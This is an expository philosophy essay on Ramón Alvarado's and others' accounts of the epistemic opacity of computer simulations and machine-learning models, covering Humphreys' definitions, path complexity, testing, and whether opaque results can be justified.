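# Ramón Alvarado on the Epistemic Opacity of Computational Methods and AI Systems

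## Humphreys' definition and the usual explanations of opacity

In the philosophy of science, a process is epistemically opaque to someone who has its result but does not know everything about the process that bears on whether to believe that result. Philosophers apply the term mostly to computers. Paul Humphreys (1950–2022), of the University of Virginia, wrote the definition that most of the literature starts from. Ramón Alvarado, of the University of Oregon, also starts from it, but disagrees with Humphreys and several others about what makes computational methods opaque.

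Alvarado earned his doctorate at the University of Kansas with the dissertation *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments* (2020). John Symons, his co-author on much of the early work, chaired the committee, and Humphreys sat on it. According to Alvarado's curriculum vitae, he joined Oregon's philosophy department in 2019. The Alvarado in "Alvarado and Humphreys (2017)", an article on big data and "representational opacity", is Rafael Alvarado, not Ramón. Rafael Alvarado, an anthropologist by training at the University of Virginia, lists the article on his curriculum vitae.

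### Simulations and trained models

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) defines a computer simulation narrowly as a program that explores a mathematical model's approximate behavior step by step. A weather simulation, for example, uses equations that treat the air as a continuous fluid. These equations generally can't be solved exactly with pen and paper, so the program divides the atmosphere into boxes and time into short intervals, and repeatedly calculates each box's new state from the old ones. The output only approximates a solution, and it can change with the programming language or the compiler (the software that turns the code into machine instructions). Other simulations have no equations for the system as a whole. They give each of many individuals a few local rules and let them interact.

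A trained machine-learning model is built differently. Programmers set up a general formula with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the outputs fit a large set of examples, such as correctly labeled photographs. Nobody writes down a rule for telling cats from dogs, and if the model has one, it is spread across the numbers.

### The two definitions

Humphreys had simulations in mind. Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss had argued that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems, and Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, replied that they raise at least four, with opacity at the head of the list. All four belong to what he called the anthropocentric predicament: people now have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities. He gave two definitions, which come to this:

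- A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at a time t if and only if there is some epistemically relevant element of the process that X does not know at t.
- A process is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of the epistemically relevant elements.

A simple example illustrates the weaker definition. Ana writes a short program that calculates loan repayments, and she knows that it rounds each month's interest down to a whole cent. Ben enters the figures and reads the total, but he doesn't know about the rounding, which affects whether anyone should believe the last few digits. The program is therefore opaque to Ben but not to Ana. It stops being opaque to Ben once he reads the code and understands every line. Ten years later, Ana has forgotten how the program works, so it has become opaque to her.

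The program itself never changed. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Alvarado complains that calling a thing opaque in this sense therefore gives no interesting information about it. How publishers bind books, for example, is opaque to most readers. The weaker definition is also very easy to satisfy, since one unknown element is enough. In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, Iñaki San Pedro calls it "weak" opacity and argues that opacity comes in degrees. Claus Beisbart likewise wants an account that lets people compare methods by how opaque they are.

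The time index in Humphreys' definition matters because opacity can disappear as mathematics advances. Frigg and Reiss had imagined mathematicians inventing new functions that would exactly solve a currently intractable model. Humphreys conceded that the relation between the model and its application would then no longer be opaque. He did not think this hurt his case, because computation is unavoidable for now. But the concession ties the opacity to a method of getting from model to result at a given stage of mathematics, not to the model alone.

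The phrase "epistemically relevant element" is the least settled part of Humphreys' definition. In a footnote, Humphreys adds that what counts as relevant depends on the kind of process. In his example, one reader of a mathematical proof takes a certain step to be part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to need stating. So two people can disagree about what there is to know, as well as differ in what they know. But if relevance is up to the user, a careless user can make any program transparent by deciding that nothing inside it matters. Some standard of relevance has to hold whatever the user thinks, and Humphreys' example does not supply one.

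In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) try to fill this gap by reading the relevant elements as the steps of a justification for the result. They defend computational reliabilism, the view that a reliable algorithm can justify belief in its results even if its workings are opaque. On their reading, an agent may lack *access* to the steps, perhaps because the machine generates and discards them too fast, or she may have access but be unable to *survey* them, meaning to check them all against the rules in finite time. Someone who already knows how the basic circuits work may take their results as given, so a machine-code program that prints "hello world" is not opaque to that person. This reading is useful, but it assumes that a result is justified by the chain of steps that produced it, which a reliabilist denies.

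### "Given the nature of" the agent

Humphreys' 2004 book had only the weaker notion. He later added the stronger one, essential opacity, because he thought the difference worth marking. Its definition does not refer to a time, and it concerns what an agent like X could ever know rather than what X happens to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia therefore treats essential opacity as a separate kind, which blocks every agent of the same nature if it blocks one. Ben's trouble with the loan program was not essential opacity.

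Durán and Formanek settle for a common-sense reading of the impossibility in Humphreys' definition. Human beings have finite time, finite space and finite minds, and some justifications are too long for anyone with those limits. They reject logical impossibility because there is no contradiction in a person checking every step of a weather simulation. Metaphysical impossibility would need a theory of human essence, which philosophers have disputed since Aristotle, and physical impossibility depends on which physical theory one adopts.

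This fits Humphreys' own emphasis, since his evidence is that no human or group of humans can *in practice* reproduce or understand such computations. He dismisses the appeal to a future computer that would calculate every state in no time as "a philosophical fantasy". A machine that performs a billion operations a second does more in one second than a person checking one operation a second could check in thirty years. Opacity depends on the size of a simulation as well as its type. Humphreys notes that people worked by hand through the first versions of Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which agents move according to how many neighbours resemble them. At that size, the model was not essentially opaque.

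A case can satisfy the stronger definition in different ways. It can be impossible for X to know *all* the elements even though X could know any *particular* one. A patient person could check any single multiplication in the weather simulation, for example, but not all of them. Other cases might involve an element that she could not understand however much time she had. Checking a sample of the steps might help when there are too many to check, but it would not help with an element beyond her understanding.

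### Opacity and black boxes

People often call an opaque system a black box, but Symons and Alvarado (2016), in *Can we trust Big Data?*, object to treating the terms as synonyms. Black-box theory began as a mathematical technique for describing how a system turns inputs into outputs without describing its internal workings. It is a practical way to work with little information. Opacity concerns knowledge and the ways people can fail to have it. On their view, every black-box problem is an instance of epistemic opacity, but some instances of opacity are not black boxes, and not all black boxes are essentially opaque.

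A lender's secret scoring program is a black box to the lender's customers, and so it is opaque to them. If the program is short and simple, this opacity is not essential, because the customers could learn all of it if the lender published it. A large climate model can be opaque even when its code is public, because there may be nobody who knows everything in it that matters. Symons and Alvarado also discuss legacy code, which is old code that later programmers inherit. Engineers can read such code and still not know how it does its job, or even what it contributes to the larger system. They often work around it because rewriting it would cost too much or because the system, such as flight control, cannot stop running.

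The claim that black-box problems are always cases of opacity holds only for problems that arise because someone does not know what is inside the box. An engineer can treat a circuit as a black box for convenience while knowing perfectly well what is in it, so the circuit is not opaque to her. Symons and Alvarado presumably mean only the first kind of case by a black-box *problem*.

### Lack of skill

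In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) sorts the existing explanations of why the relevant elements are inaccessible into three groups. Jenna Burrell and Andreas Kaminski attribute opacity to a lack of technical skill, Nicole Saam and Christoph Hubig to a failure to meet standards of good practice, and Humphreys to the nature of the agent. Alvarado objects that all three explanations attribute opacity to the agent's limitations. He thinks that some opacity in simulations and machine learning, which he calls agent-neutral or agent-independent, does not come from such limitations.

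The sorting is rough, and Burrell's account fits it badly. Her 2016 paper *How the machine "thinks"* distinguishes three kinds of opacity in machine learning. The first is deliberate secrecy, where a company or a state conceals its algorithm to protect itself or to deceive. The second is technical illiteracy, because reading and writing code is a specialist skill that most people lack. The third comes from a mismatch between machine learning's mathematical optimisation over very many variables at once and the scale and style of human reasoning.

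Of Burrell's three kinds of opacity, only illiteracy is a lack of skill, which a programming course could help with. A first-rate programmer shut out by a trade secret lacks permission, and the remedy is disclosure or an outside audit. The mismatch has even less to do with training, since the specialists who built the model face it too.

Eric Schliesser, in *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, observes that Burrell never defines opacity, and that only the mismatch is a variant of what Humphreys meant. That is right about Humphreys' main concern, but secrecy and illiteracy also meet his weaker definition, because in both cases someone does not know a relevant element. Only the mismatch could plausibly be essential opacity. It is less clear that the mismatch is a limitation *of the agent*, since it depends on the method as well. Burrell's account may therefore be closer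 to Alvarado's own than Alvarado's label for it suggests.

Kaminski is also hard to classify. He and Hubig wrote a pragmatic account of simulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises as saying that people trust the modellers and their practices more than the models. On such a view, it is natural to explain opacity by what the people involved can or cannot do. But Kaminski later wrote with Michael Resch and Uwe Küster about "mathematical opacity", a phrase that itself suggests something other than a lack of skill.

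### Bad practice

Hubig's place in this group follows from the same pragmatic account. If simulations earn trust through good craft, poor craft is an obvious possible cause when nobody can follow one. Saam is harder to place, because the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes phrases of Saam's that distinguish "sloppy modeling" and poor understanding from plain complexity as reasons why a process is opaque. On that evidence, Saam seems to treat bad practice as one source of opacity among several.

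In *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* (2016), Julian Newman argues that simulations are opaque because their developers fail to adopt good software engineering practices, not because of any human limitations. These practices manage human error and keep a program maintainable. Without them, a project builds up "technical debt", the extra work that earlier shortcuts create later. This debt results in confirmation holism, the condition in which a complex model can be tested only as a whole, so nobody can tell which part is responsible for a success or failure. Newman also rejects Humphreys' view that computational models are superior epistemic authorities.

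Newman claims that "well architected software is not epistemically opaque", because its modular structure helps people find and correct errors. Durán and Formanek quote this claim and answer that good engineering creates opacity of its own. Programmers practise information hiding, which means they hide details that matter at a lower level so that people working at a higher level can ignore them. Symons and Alvarado add that modules can each pass their tests and still interact in ways that nobody has tested.

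The reply from information hiding only partly succeeds. A programmer who uses a module without looking inside does not know all of its elements, so it is opaque to her in the weaker sense. But Newman denies that human nature puts the elements out of reach, and a module that someone can open is no evidence against him. The point about interactions is more damaging, because interactions remain even when the modules are tidy.

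Legacy code is probably the best example for Newman's view, since better documentation would have prevented much of the trouble. The hardest example for him is a clean, well-documented program that performs trillions of operations in a run. Nobody can follow the run, even though anyone competent can read the code. Newman could answer that single operations are not epistemically relevant, and that a scientist only needs to know that the code is sound and well tested. Humphreys would then have to explain why the operations matter. Their disagreement therefore depends on what counts as "epistemically relevant", which Humphreys left to vary with the kind of process.

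### The nature of the agent

Of the three explanations, only Humphreys' own gives no way to remove opacity, because training, better engineering and teamwork don't change the limits that come with being human. Humphreys accepts that big science also involves projects that no single person fully understands, but he holds that the sources of opacity in computational science are very different. Before the 1940s, he says, scientists could not automate the path from theory to application in a way that put parts of it completely beyond human inspection.

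In 2021 Alvarado reads Humphreys as locating the cause of opacity in the agent. In 2016, however, Symons and Alvarado had taken the same definition to pick out difficulties that are features of the systems, and not merely contingent limitations of researchers or their teams. Humphreys' text gives some support to both readings. He attributes opacity to the inability of human cognition to follow the details, but he also says that the dynamic, temporal character of the computation produces essential opacity. The definition doesn't settle which reading is right, because "given the nature of X" specifies only for whom knowledge of all the elements is impossible. The reason could lie in X, in the process, or in how the two compare.

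## Opacity that an agent's limits do not explain

Symons and Alvarado attribute this opacity mainly to the process. They criticise scholars of Big Data for dwelling on human bias, which affects every kind of inquiry, and argue that the most important problems with large software systems come from the software itself. Their examples, which don't all support this conclusion equally well, include legacy code, weak emergence and the number of paths through a program.

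### Legacy code and weak emergence

Legacy code is the weakest example of opacity that an agent's limits do not explain. Symons and Alvarado contrast it with the hardware in a big science project, where an engineer who knows what a part is for can often work out how it does its job. New code that works around the old code may add to the opacity. But someone once understood the old code, and if the original programmer came back, she could perhaps explain it without any change to the code. Symons and Alvarado themselves present the case as an effect of the social nature of software.

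Weak emergence is closer to what they need. A pattern is weakly emergent if it results from the parts of a system and their interactions, but people can find out that it will appear only by running the system or a simulation of it. A simple example is John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of squares that are each on or off. At every step, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off comes on if exactly three are. Although there is nothing in these rules about gliders or movement, they produce the "glider", a group of five squares that reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps.

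Symons and Alvarado write that nobody can deduce such patterns from the elements of the simulation or reduce them to those elements. This claim is stronger than the notion they cite, the philosopher Mark Bedau's weak emergence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, weak emergence allows the whole to be reduced to its parts in principle, though not in practice. The reduction would require someone to "crawl the causal web", working through the interactions one after another, as anyone can do for a glider on squared paper.

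A large simulation has far too many steps for a person to check, but each step still follows from the one before. In his 2004 book, Humphreys wrote that such a process would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine every step. He concluded that the practical need for speed is the root cause of all opacity in this area. The lack of a shortcut is a fact about the system and holds for everyone, but it makes the system opaque only to someone who can't work through every step.

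### Counting the paths

Path complexity is the number of routes execution can take through a program. Suppose a weather program contains the instruction "if the temperature is below zero, treat the water as ice; otherwise, treat it as liquid". This instruction creates two paths. Adding a second, independent conditional brings the total to four, and *n* independent conditionals give 2ⁿ.

Symons and Alvarado say that even the simplest programs have more than 1,000 lines, with an average of one conditional for every ten lines. A 1,000-line program would have 100 conditionals and up to 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion tests a second, testing every path would take about 4 × 10¹³ years, or about 2,900 times the age of the universe. At the same rate, a 300-line program would take about a second, a 500-line program 13 days and a 600-line program 37 years. Scientific programs commonly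 have hundreds of thousands of lines, and the number of paths through a 100,000-line program could have more than 3,000 digits.

Assuming a billion tests a second is also very generous. At that rate, 10⁸ tests would take a tenth of a second, but if each test meant running a simulation for an hour, they would take more than 11,000 years. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Symons and his co-author Jack Horner, who call it intractable to test every path in a system with more than 10⁸ paths.

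2¹⁰⁰ paths is an upper limit, reached only if the conditionals are independent. If one tests whether the temperature is below zero and the next tests whether it is below minus ten, one of the four combinations of results can never occur. But loops can increase the number of paths. A single conditional inside a loop that repeats 100 times can produce 2¹⁰⁰ paths in a few lines of code.

A program can have a huge number of paths without being opaque. Imagine a program that reads 100 numbers and removes the minus sign from any that are negative. It has 2¹⁰⁰ paths, but anyone who can read the code can see that it is right on all of them, because what it does to one number has no effect on the others. Symons and Alvarado concentrate on testing, but reasoning about the code can also show how it behaves on every path. Their argument therefore also needs the premise that the conditionals in real scientific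 software affect one another in ways that no manageable piece of reasoning covers. This is plausible for much of that software, but the number of paths alone doesn't establish it.

A second difficulty is that Humphreys' definition concerns the process that led to a result, and that process includes only the path the run took. If Ana records that path and checks every step, she knows how her program reached this answer. The other paths matter when she wonders whether to trust the program tomorrow with different inputs. Alvarado's later work suits this wider concern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry he co-wrote, he argued in 2025 that opacity in technical artifacts matters most when someone is trying to find out how a thing fails, and not just how it works. A failure could occur on any unexamined path. But this changes what there is to know, from the elements of one process to the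 behaviour of a device in all conditions.

### Dividing the program into modules

Modularity reduces the number of paths to test but, as Symons and Alvarado point out, testing modules separately leaves their interactions untested. If programmers divide the 1,000-line program into ten modules with ten conditionals each, each module has at most 1,024 paths, so testing them all separately takes at most 10,240 tests instead of about 10³⁰. But ten such modules in a row have up to 1,024¹⁰ combined paths, the same 2¹⁰⁰ as the undivided program.

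The combined paths need testing if modules can change each other's data, or if one module relies on something that another doesn't guarantee. But if each module gives the right output for every input it can receive, and passes on nothing else, the whole chain is right too.

Symons and Alvarado think that real scientific software is often more like a patchwork than a single planned structure. They point to climate models, in which many assumptions, approximations and simplified formulas each have their own code. They say integration is so hard that seventy years of work have improved accuracy by an average of only a day per decade. But the article they cite for this figure is about weather prediction, and its title calls the progress a "quiet revolution". Sparse observations and the atmosphere's sensitivity to small errors also limit forecasts, so the figure is weak evidence that modules are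 hard to integrate.

Particle physics is a better test. In *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, Boge and Grünke describe the simulations behind ATLAS, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. One group of programs simulates a collision in stages, from the first interaction between particles inside the protons, through a shower of further particles, to the decay of the unstable ones. Another program simulates how the surviving particles pass through the detector, using models from atomic, solid-state, nuclear and particle physics. Some of these models rest largely on theory, and others are little more than collections of data.

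Boge and Grünke attribute the opacity of such simulations to complexity, but they call it contingent. In their view, physicists can overcome it to a certain extent, and do so exceptionally well in this field, partly by learning how the models relate to one another. Physicists can learn more about the models without making them any less complicated, so opacity can come from the system and still decrease as people learn about it.

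### Alvarado's argument

That possibility causes trouble for the argument of *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, where Alvarado generalises the complaint about agent-based explanations. His reasoning runs:

1. Some instances of opacity, particularly in simulations and machine learning, do not arise from an agent's epistemic limitations.
2. These instances are not responsive to those limitations either.
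3. Therefore, the limitations do not explain them.
4. Accounts that explain opacity by agents' limitations therefore give a limited picture of its kinds and sources.

The second premise suggests testing whether opacity changes when the agent's limitations change but the system stays the same. Ben's loan program stops being opaque to him when he learns to read it, so its opacity depends on his limitations. Alvarado needs a case in which no such change in the agent would reduce the opacity.

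He calls such cases agent-neutral and agent-independent. In the ordinary sense of these terms, rather than by any definition of Alvarado's, opacity is agent-neutral within a group if every member faces it alike. It is agent-independent if it would remain even for an agent with no limitations. On this reading, a case can be neutral among all human beings without being agent-independent.

Humphreys defines opacity as opacity *to* someone, but this allows the cause of the opacity to be independent of agents, as Alvarado needs it to be. Solubility is also relative, since sugar dissolves in water but not in oil, yet the structure of sugar is part of the explanation. Beisbart treats opacity in a similar way, as a method's disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. The disposition belongs to the method, although he measures it by how difficult it is for humans to attain that knowledge and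 understanding.

### A knower without limits

The demon in Boge and Grünke's title goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intellect that knows every law of nature and the position of every particle, and can calculate the whole future from them. Such an intellect could go through all 2¹⁰⁰ paths of the 1,000-line program, find any errors, and know everything about how the program behaves, so the program would not be opaque to it. An enormous change in the agent's limitations would therefore remove the opacity due to path complexity, so on the reading above this opacity is not agent-independent.

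This opacity is arguably agent-neutral among finite agents. Neither training nor replacing a person with a team changes the number of paths. Faster machines help only with small programs. A million machines, each a million times faster than the one in the example, would finish the 1,000-line program in about 40 years, but a program twice as long would take them about 5 × 10³¹ years. Any being with a finite amount of time faces the same obstacle, so blaming it on human cognition in particular would be misleading.

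Humphreys could accept all this. His stronger definition refers to the nature of agent X, and X may be any finite being. Path complexity would then be essential opacity for a much larger class of agents than he had in mind. Path complexity counts against explanations of opacity that cite lack of skill or bad practice, but it counts against Humphreys only if "the nature of the agent" has to mean something specific to humans.

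The theory of computation gives Alvarado a harder case. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no step-by-step procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever finish. Extra time does not solve this, because someone who waits for a program that never finishes will never get an answer. The obstacle applies to every agent that works by following a procedure. However, a being that could survey an infinite run all at once would know the answer. Most scientific simulations stop after a preset number of steps, so their opacity usually has other causes.

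Boge and Grünke argue that there is a fundamental kind of opacity as well as contingent kinds, but that all of them are continuous with opacity in science done without computers. If they are right, the existence of a fundamental kind would not help Alvarado show that computational methods are special.

### Causes on both sides

The opacity comes from both the program and the agent's limitations, although the demon case might suggest that the limitations alone are the cause. If a man can't lift a 300-kilogram boulder, he fails because it is heavy and because he isn't stronger. A lighter boulder or a stronger man would change the outcome. In the same way, a program with 2¹⁰⁰ interacting paths is opaque to Ana because it has so many paths and because her time is finite.

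Which cause we should cite depends on what we are comparing. The loan program is opaque to Ben but not to Ana because of a difference between the two people. But if Ana can know all about a 50-line program and nobody can know all about a 100,000-line one, the difference between the programs explains why. Agent-based accounts are poor at explaining this second contrast because the agents are the same in both cases. This is probably the best result that Alvarado can get from path complexity. It supports his conclusion that the usual accounts are incomplete, but not the step from "the system is a cause" to "the agent's limitations explain nothing".

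Some causes of opacity, such as deadlines, don't fit neatly on either side because they are neither features of the program nor part of anyone's nature. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, describes opacity as the inability to survey the steps from input to output in time for the person who has to decide. The opacity may disappear if the same person has another month. Schliesser deliberately leaves open how far the problem comes from physical reality and how far from a judgement about costs and benefits. His earlier *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* notes that the causes may vary with the context or the agent, so policy should pay attention to the source.

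Treating opacity as a matter of degree makes these mixed cases easier to describe. By Humphreys' weaker definition, a program whose modules have all passed their tests may be as opaque as one that nobody has examined. San Pedro uses degrees to bring the concept closer to modelling practice, and modellers treat the tested program as an improvement. If opacity comes in degrees, responsiveness can be partial. Better tools and more time remove some of the difficulty, and the agent-neutral part is what remains for every finite agent. The drawback for Alvarado is that this part is no longer a separate kind of opacity with a sharp boundary.

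### Learned representations

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, usually with few explicit conditionals. Boge and Grünke explain the idea with a network that computes "exclusive or": the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Two "hidden" units stand between the inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the output, *y*. One choice of numbers that works is:

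*h*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂

*h*₂ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1

*y* = max(0, *h*₁) − 2 × max(0, *h*₂)

Each hidden unit computes max(0, *h*), so it passes on its total *h* if that is positive and zero otherwise. When only one input is 1, the hidden units pass on 1 and 0, so the output is 1. When both inputs are 1, they pass on 2 and 1, so the output is 2 − (2 × 1) = 0. The first unit counts the inputs that are 1, and the second is active only when both are.

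Each of these units is in effect a two-way conditional, so a network with 100 of them has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units. The earlier reservations apply here too. In the small network, only three of the four combinations can occur with these inputs, because the second unit is never active without the first.

The weights of a trained network puzzle people more than the number of combinations does. Weights are the numbers that multiply each unit's inputs. Training sets them, and no programmer has a reason for each value. Different weights can also give exactly the same outputs, as happens here if someone doubles every number in the formulas for *h*₁ and *h*₂ and halves the two multipliers in the last line. In larger networks, the information about a feature such as a vehicle's colour may be spread over many units. Boge and Grünke therefore attribute the opacity of deep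 learning to the method, but that of simulations to complexity. They regard both as contingent, with different remedies.

One result can involve both a neural network and a simulation. Physicists use networks to separate possible signs of new particles from background events, and they often train these networks on simulated collisions. Anyone deciding whether to believe the network's classification then has to consider the simulation as well.

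Laplace's demon could calculate the output of any network for any input. Whether the network would be transparent to it depends on what counts as an epistemically relevant element. The network would be transparent if only the arithmetic counts, but if what a pattern of activity stands for also counts, the demon could have every number and still lack an interpretation. Beisbart's account covers the second case, because it mentions understanding as well as knowledge. So does Alvarado's 2020 chapter *Opacity, Big Data, Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Democratic Processes*, which describes opacity as the inability to "access, examine or even identify" relevant aspects of a system's workings. An engineer may have access to every weight in a network and be able to examine any of them, yet be unable to identify the ones that matter. Rafael Alvarado and Humphreys' term "representational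 opacity" applies to roughly this situation, in which people cannot interpret the representations a computational system uses.

This missing interpretation looks like the best candidate for opacity that no amount of time would cure. Whether it is independent of agents depends on why the interpretation is missing. If people could interpret the patterns with different concepts, the opacity comes from a mismatch between network and person, much as Burrell described, and a change in the person could reduce it. If the patterns do stand for something, but every accurate description of it is too long for any finite mind, the opacity is agent-neutral in the same way as path complexity. If there is no fact about what a pattern stands for, there is nothing for the demon to be ignorant of, and by Humphreys' definition the missing interpretation would not make the network opaque.

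## Whether opaque results can be justified

Forecasters and physicists can rarely remove the opacity of the programs they use, but they still have to decide whether to believe the results. They might test the program from outside, trust it by default, or argue that a reliable program justifies belief in its results however opaque it is. Alvarado criticizes all three approaches, partly in joint work with Symons.

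### Severe tests and the distribution of errors

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues that a hypothesis earns support only by passing tests that would probably have exposed it if it were false. As Symons and Alvarado present her definition, a hypothesis H passes a severe test under two conditions:

- The data agree with H.
- If H were false, the test would very probably have produced data that agree with H less well.

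A thermometer stuck at 37 degrees gives a reading consistent with the hypothesis that a patient has no fever. But it would show 37 degrees for a feverish patient too, so the test is not severe.

Wendy Parker applies this idea to simulations. In her view, a simulation's results are good evidence for a hypothesis to the degree that they fit it and would not have fitted it if it had been false. To show that the results would not have fitted a false hypothesis, modellers have to rule out the errors that could have produced the fit by accident. For example, they might halve the time step and see whether the results change. Parker concedes that severe tests of simulations are rare, and that errors in the underlying model are especially hard to rule out.

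Symons and Alvarado object that the usual statistical methods do not apply to software because these methods require errors to be distributed somewhat randomly. That is a reasonable assumption about natural systems, but in software one programmer's misunderstanding might put a mistake in every routine that deals with ice and in no others. Only exhaustive testing could reveal the actual distribution, and path complexity makes such testing impossible. The argument comes from Symons's work with Jack Horner, and the two defended it in a 2014 reply to the philosophers of computing Nicola Angius and Giuseppe Primiero.

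The standard answer is that the randomness can come from the tester. A pollster can estimate how many people in a town are left-handed by drawing names at random, even if left-handers are clustered on certain streets. In the same way, a tester can draw inputs at random from those a program receives in normal use. If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 3,000, this is about 5%. So after 3,000 runs without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, however the errors cluster in the code.

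In Mayo's terms, the hypothesis that the failure rate is below 0.1% has passed a severe test. The same runs don't severely test the hypothesis that the program contains no errors, because an error that affects one run in 10,000 would have about a 74% chance of appearing in none of the 3,000 runs.

Symons and Alvarado are therefore wrong if they mean that sampling can't reveal how reliable a program is. But sampling doesn't show where the errors are, and it becomes slow when even rare failures matter. Bringing the limit down to one failure in a million takes about three million successful runs, or some 340 years if each run lasts an hour. The tester also has to be able to recognise a failure. Ana can do this for a loan total by calculating it another way, but nobody has the correct answer for the climate in 2100 to compare a program's result with.

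The result also holds only while people use the program in the same way. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose engineers reused software from Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after launch, a value representing the new rocket's horizontal velocity exceeded 32,767, the largest number the software could store in the space available. The rocket went off course and destroyed itself. Ariane 4's successful flights did not show that the software would work on Ariane 5, because the new rocket flew differently. An engineer who examined the code with the new trajectory in mind could have found the limit before launch. Durán notes that formal verification, which checks a program by mathematical proof, would have detected the fault.

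### Google Flu Trends

Symons and Alvarado illustrate their worry with Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 to estimate the spread of flu from people's searches. Google hoped it would be faster than clinics' reports to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It missed the 2009 flu pandemic, and after Google changed the algorithm, it repeatedly overestimated cases. Citing David Lazer and colleagues, Symons and Alvarado write that its estimates were far too high "100 times out of 108" during the 2011–12 flu season. If these are weekly estimates, the period must be wrong, because 108 weeks is about two years.

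Researchers have proposed several causes for the bad estimates. Some point out that the 2009 outbreak came at an unusual time of year, when people describe the same symptoms in different words. Others cite differences in age and region. Lazer and colleagues suspect that Google's changes to its search engine altered what people typed. Symons and Alvarado add path complexity and legacy code, but they don't identify a coding error that caused the bad estimates. Comparing the estimates with the clinics' reports was enough to show that they were wrong, without inspecting the program. The program's opacity became a problem afterwards, when people tried to find out why it had failed.

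### Trust by default

An epistemic entitlement is a right to hold a belief without having evidence for it, as long as there is no reason for doubt. For example, people trust their eyes without knowing how eyes work. The philosopher Tyler Burge extends this to what other people say. His Acceptance Principle allows a person to accept whatever someone presents as true, if she understands it and has no stronger reason to reject it. He argues that children could not learn a language without this default.

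Burge also describes *transparent conveyors*, which pass on content without altering it or adding to its justification. When a mathematician remembers an earlier line of a proof, her memory preserves the line, but facts about her memory do not become part of the proof. In 2014 Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms used Burge's ideas to argue that opacity alone is no reason to doubt a simulation. They argued that a computation that handles mathematical content properly can preserve it as memory does. They accepted that simulations differ from computer proofs in this respect, so they also compared simulations to experts, whom people rightly believe without access to their thought processes.

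Symons and Alvarado replied in 2019, and Alvarado later expanded the reply. They deny that simulations are transparent conveyors, because each stage between the equations and the output needs its own justification. One such stage is discretisation, which divides space and time into steps.

A correct equation and correct arithmetic aren't enough to justify a program's output. Suppose a cup of coffee is 60 degrees warmer than the room, and the difference *T* shrinks according to d*T*/d*t* = −*T*, with time in hours. The exact difference after one hour is about 22.1 degrees. A program that works in six-minute steps subtracts a tenth of the difference each time and gets 20.9 degrees. With three-hour steps, it subtracts three times the difference. Its arithmetic is still correct, but its results have the coffee 120 degrees colder than the room after one step and 240 degrees warmer after two.

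This example doesn't quite refute Barberousse and Vorms, because a mathematician can prove that the steps must be shorter than two hours for the calculated difference to die away. The extra justification is then as mathematical as the equation itself. But generally no proof covers everything in a full weather model, and modellers choose their methods partly as engineering compromises and check the results against observations. Computers also round numbers, and programmers make mistakes. Horner and Symons reviewed four decades of software studies and found errors in one or two lines in every hundred, which would mean 1,000 to 2,000 faulty lines in a 100,000-line program.

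The comparison with experts fails for another reason. A television viewer can reasonably believe a meteorologist because other people have checked her training and record. But the meteorologist can't justify believing a simulation by calling it an expert, since her job is to find out whether it deserves belief. Simulations also differ from memory and testimony because people had plenty of knowledge before simulations existed, so knowledge is possible without trusting them.

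Alvarado adds that science exists partly to overcome the limits of everyday belief. A quick look and a sniff are enough to decide whether a mango is still edible, but laboratory work requires more careful testing. He also separates practical reasons from epistemic ones. A researcher with no time to check a colleague's code may have to use it anyway, but her lack of time doesn't make the results more likely to be true.

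A defender of entitlement could accept much of this, because entitlements lapse when there is reason for doubt. Software's error rates might be such a reason, although memory and testimony are fallible too, and Burge doesn't think their general fallibility cancels the default entitlement. The objection about credentials is harder to answer. Under that objection, Ben could still trust a loan total by default, but whoever has to decide whether the program is fit for use could not.

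Beisbart has a more careful version of the view. He holds that a scientist is justified in believing a simulation's result if she is justified in believing its equations and has sufficient reason to think the simulation works as intended. Alvarado replies that whether it works as intended is the open question. He is right, but Beisbart does require the scientist to have a reason to think it does, so they disagree mostly about how good that reason has to be.

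### The mechanical oracle

Users might cite a long record of success as their reason for trusting opaque results. Symons and Alvarado test this idea with a thought experiment about a civilisation that relies on black boxes with blinking lights. Nobody remembers where the boxes came from or can get an explanation of how they work. But their predictions about hurricanes, epidemics and the economy are almost always right, and people who follow them do better than those who don't. Eventually the whole society considers it unethical to ignore the boxes when making an important decision.

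Symons and Alvarado argue that these people are not doing science. They are criticizing the pragmatism they find in Hubig and Kaminski's view that small engineering successes can ground trust in simulations. A scientist would want to know why a box that predicted perfectly worked, but if predictive success were all that mattered, there would be nothing left to ask.

That is a good argument about the aims of science, but it doesn't show that the believers are wrong to expect a hurricane when a box predicts one. The boxes' record gives them evidence, so they aren't relying on an entitlement. Alvarado allows that refusing to use the boxes in a crisis could count as irrational. But the believers can't tell when the boxes will stop working. If the climate changed, or someone asked a new kind of question, they would be in the same position as Ariane 5's engineers, but with no code to examine.

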